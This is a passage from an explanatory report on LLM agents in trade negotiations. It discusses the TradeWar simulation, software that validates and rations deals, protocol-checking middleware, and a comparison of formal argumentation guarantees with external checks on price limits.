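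In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) built a simulated world of this kind, in which six countries negotiate over tariffs and shares of trade. After the countries sign a deal, software converts it into a standard form that states the parties, the product, the direction of trade, the type of term, its size and its duration. The software rejects any term that is impossible or that it can't interpret. Countries can therefore agree on something vague, such as "market access", without changing anything in the simulation.

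A valid deal can also affect suppliers that were not party to it. Suppose an importer buys 50% of its cobalt from A, 30% from B and 20% from C, then grants C a share of 40%. The software reduces A and B in proportion, to 37.5% and 22.5%. If an exporter with 100 units has agreed to supply 80 to one country and 70 to another, the software rations what it delivers, and countries with equal priority get about 53 and 47 units. Arisaka and Ito's resource safety would stop both full deliveries from taking place together. TradeWar allows the exporter to promise more than it has, but not to deliver it.

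Acceptance rate was a poor guide to results here too. A language model with a simple prompt had 75% of its proposals accepted but scored only 57.1 on a 100-point index of economic health. An agent that also learned from the outcomes of its earlier deals had 85% accepted and scored 68.8. Kong and colleagues compare whole agents, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the arguments.

The software can also check messages before the agents reach a deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests a program that sits between two agents and returns any message that breaks the protocol, such as an offer that hands out more than 100% of an item. It passes on suspicious but legal moves with a warning. In the test trade, the best deal is worth 400 points and an even split is worth 300. There were 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models. With a structured protocol, every negotiation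 ended in agreement, with or without the checks. The checks made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average, which went from 76% to 78% of the maximum for one model and stayed at about 83% for the other.

In a console sale, a fuller set of checks could work like this:

1. The two models talk until one fills in a form with the item, the price and the parties.
2. The software checks that the shop has an unreserved console, that the buyer has enough money left after his other promises, and that the price is within both sides' limits.
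3. Both models sign the same form.
4. The software moves the money and the console in a single step.

For weaker models, Liang and Xu also recommend a test of expected profit, which would have stopped every irrational contract in their experiment. Each side needs its own test because only the buyer knows the demand.

The table compares the guarantees of this design with those of a formal argumentation model such as Arisaka and Ito's.

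| Guarantee | Formal argumentation model | Free talk with outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| No holding falls below zero | Yes, through resource safety | Yes, if every transfer goes through the software |
| Payment and delivery happen together | Yes, through a handshake | Yes, if the software makes both in one step |
| Nobody exceeds a price limit | Only if the designer adds a condition | Yes, if the model can't change the limit |
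| The accepted arguments answer every attack on them | Yes, for the attacks in the graph | No |
| The arguments are true | No | No |

The outside checks work regardless of what the models write, so they don't depend on anyone extracting the arguments correctly. But they can't detect when a buyer pays a permitted price for a console that won't play his discs.

A fixed price limit blocks good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose the buyer's limit is $320, and the seller truthfully says that the console comes with a $100 game the buyer was already planning to buy. The bundle is now worth up to $420 to the buyer, but the software will still refuse a price of $360. The same would happen on Xu and Zhu's platform, which sets its cap before talks begin. If the model can raise the limit by itself, a seller can lie about including a game. A safer rule would let the software raise the limit only after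 it has confirmed that the game is part of the signed deal.
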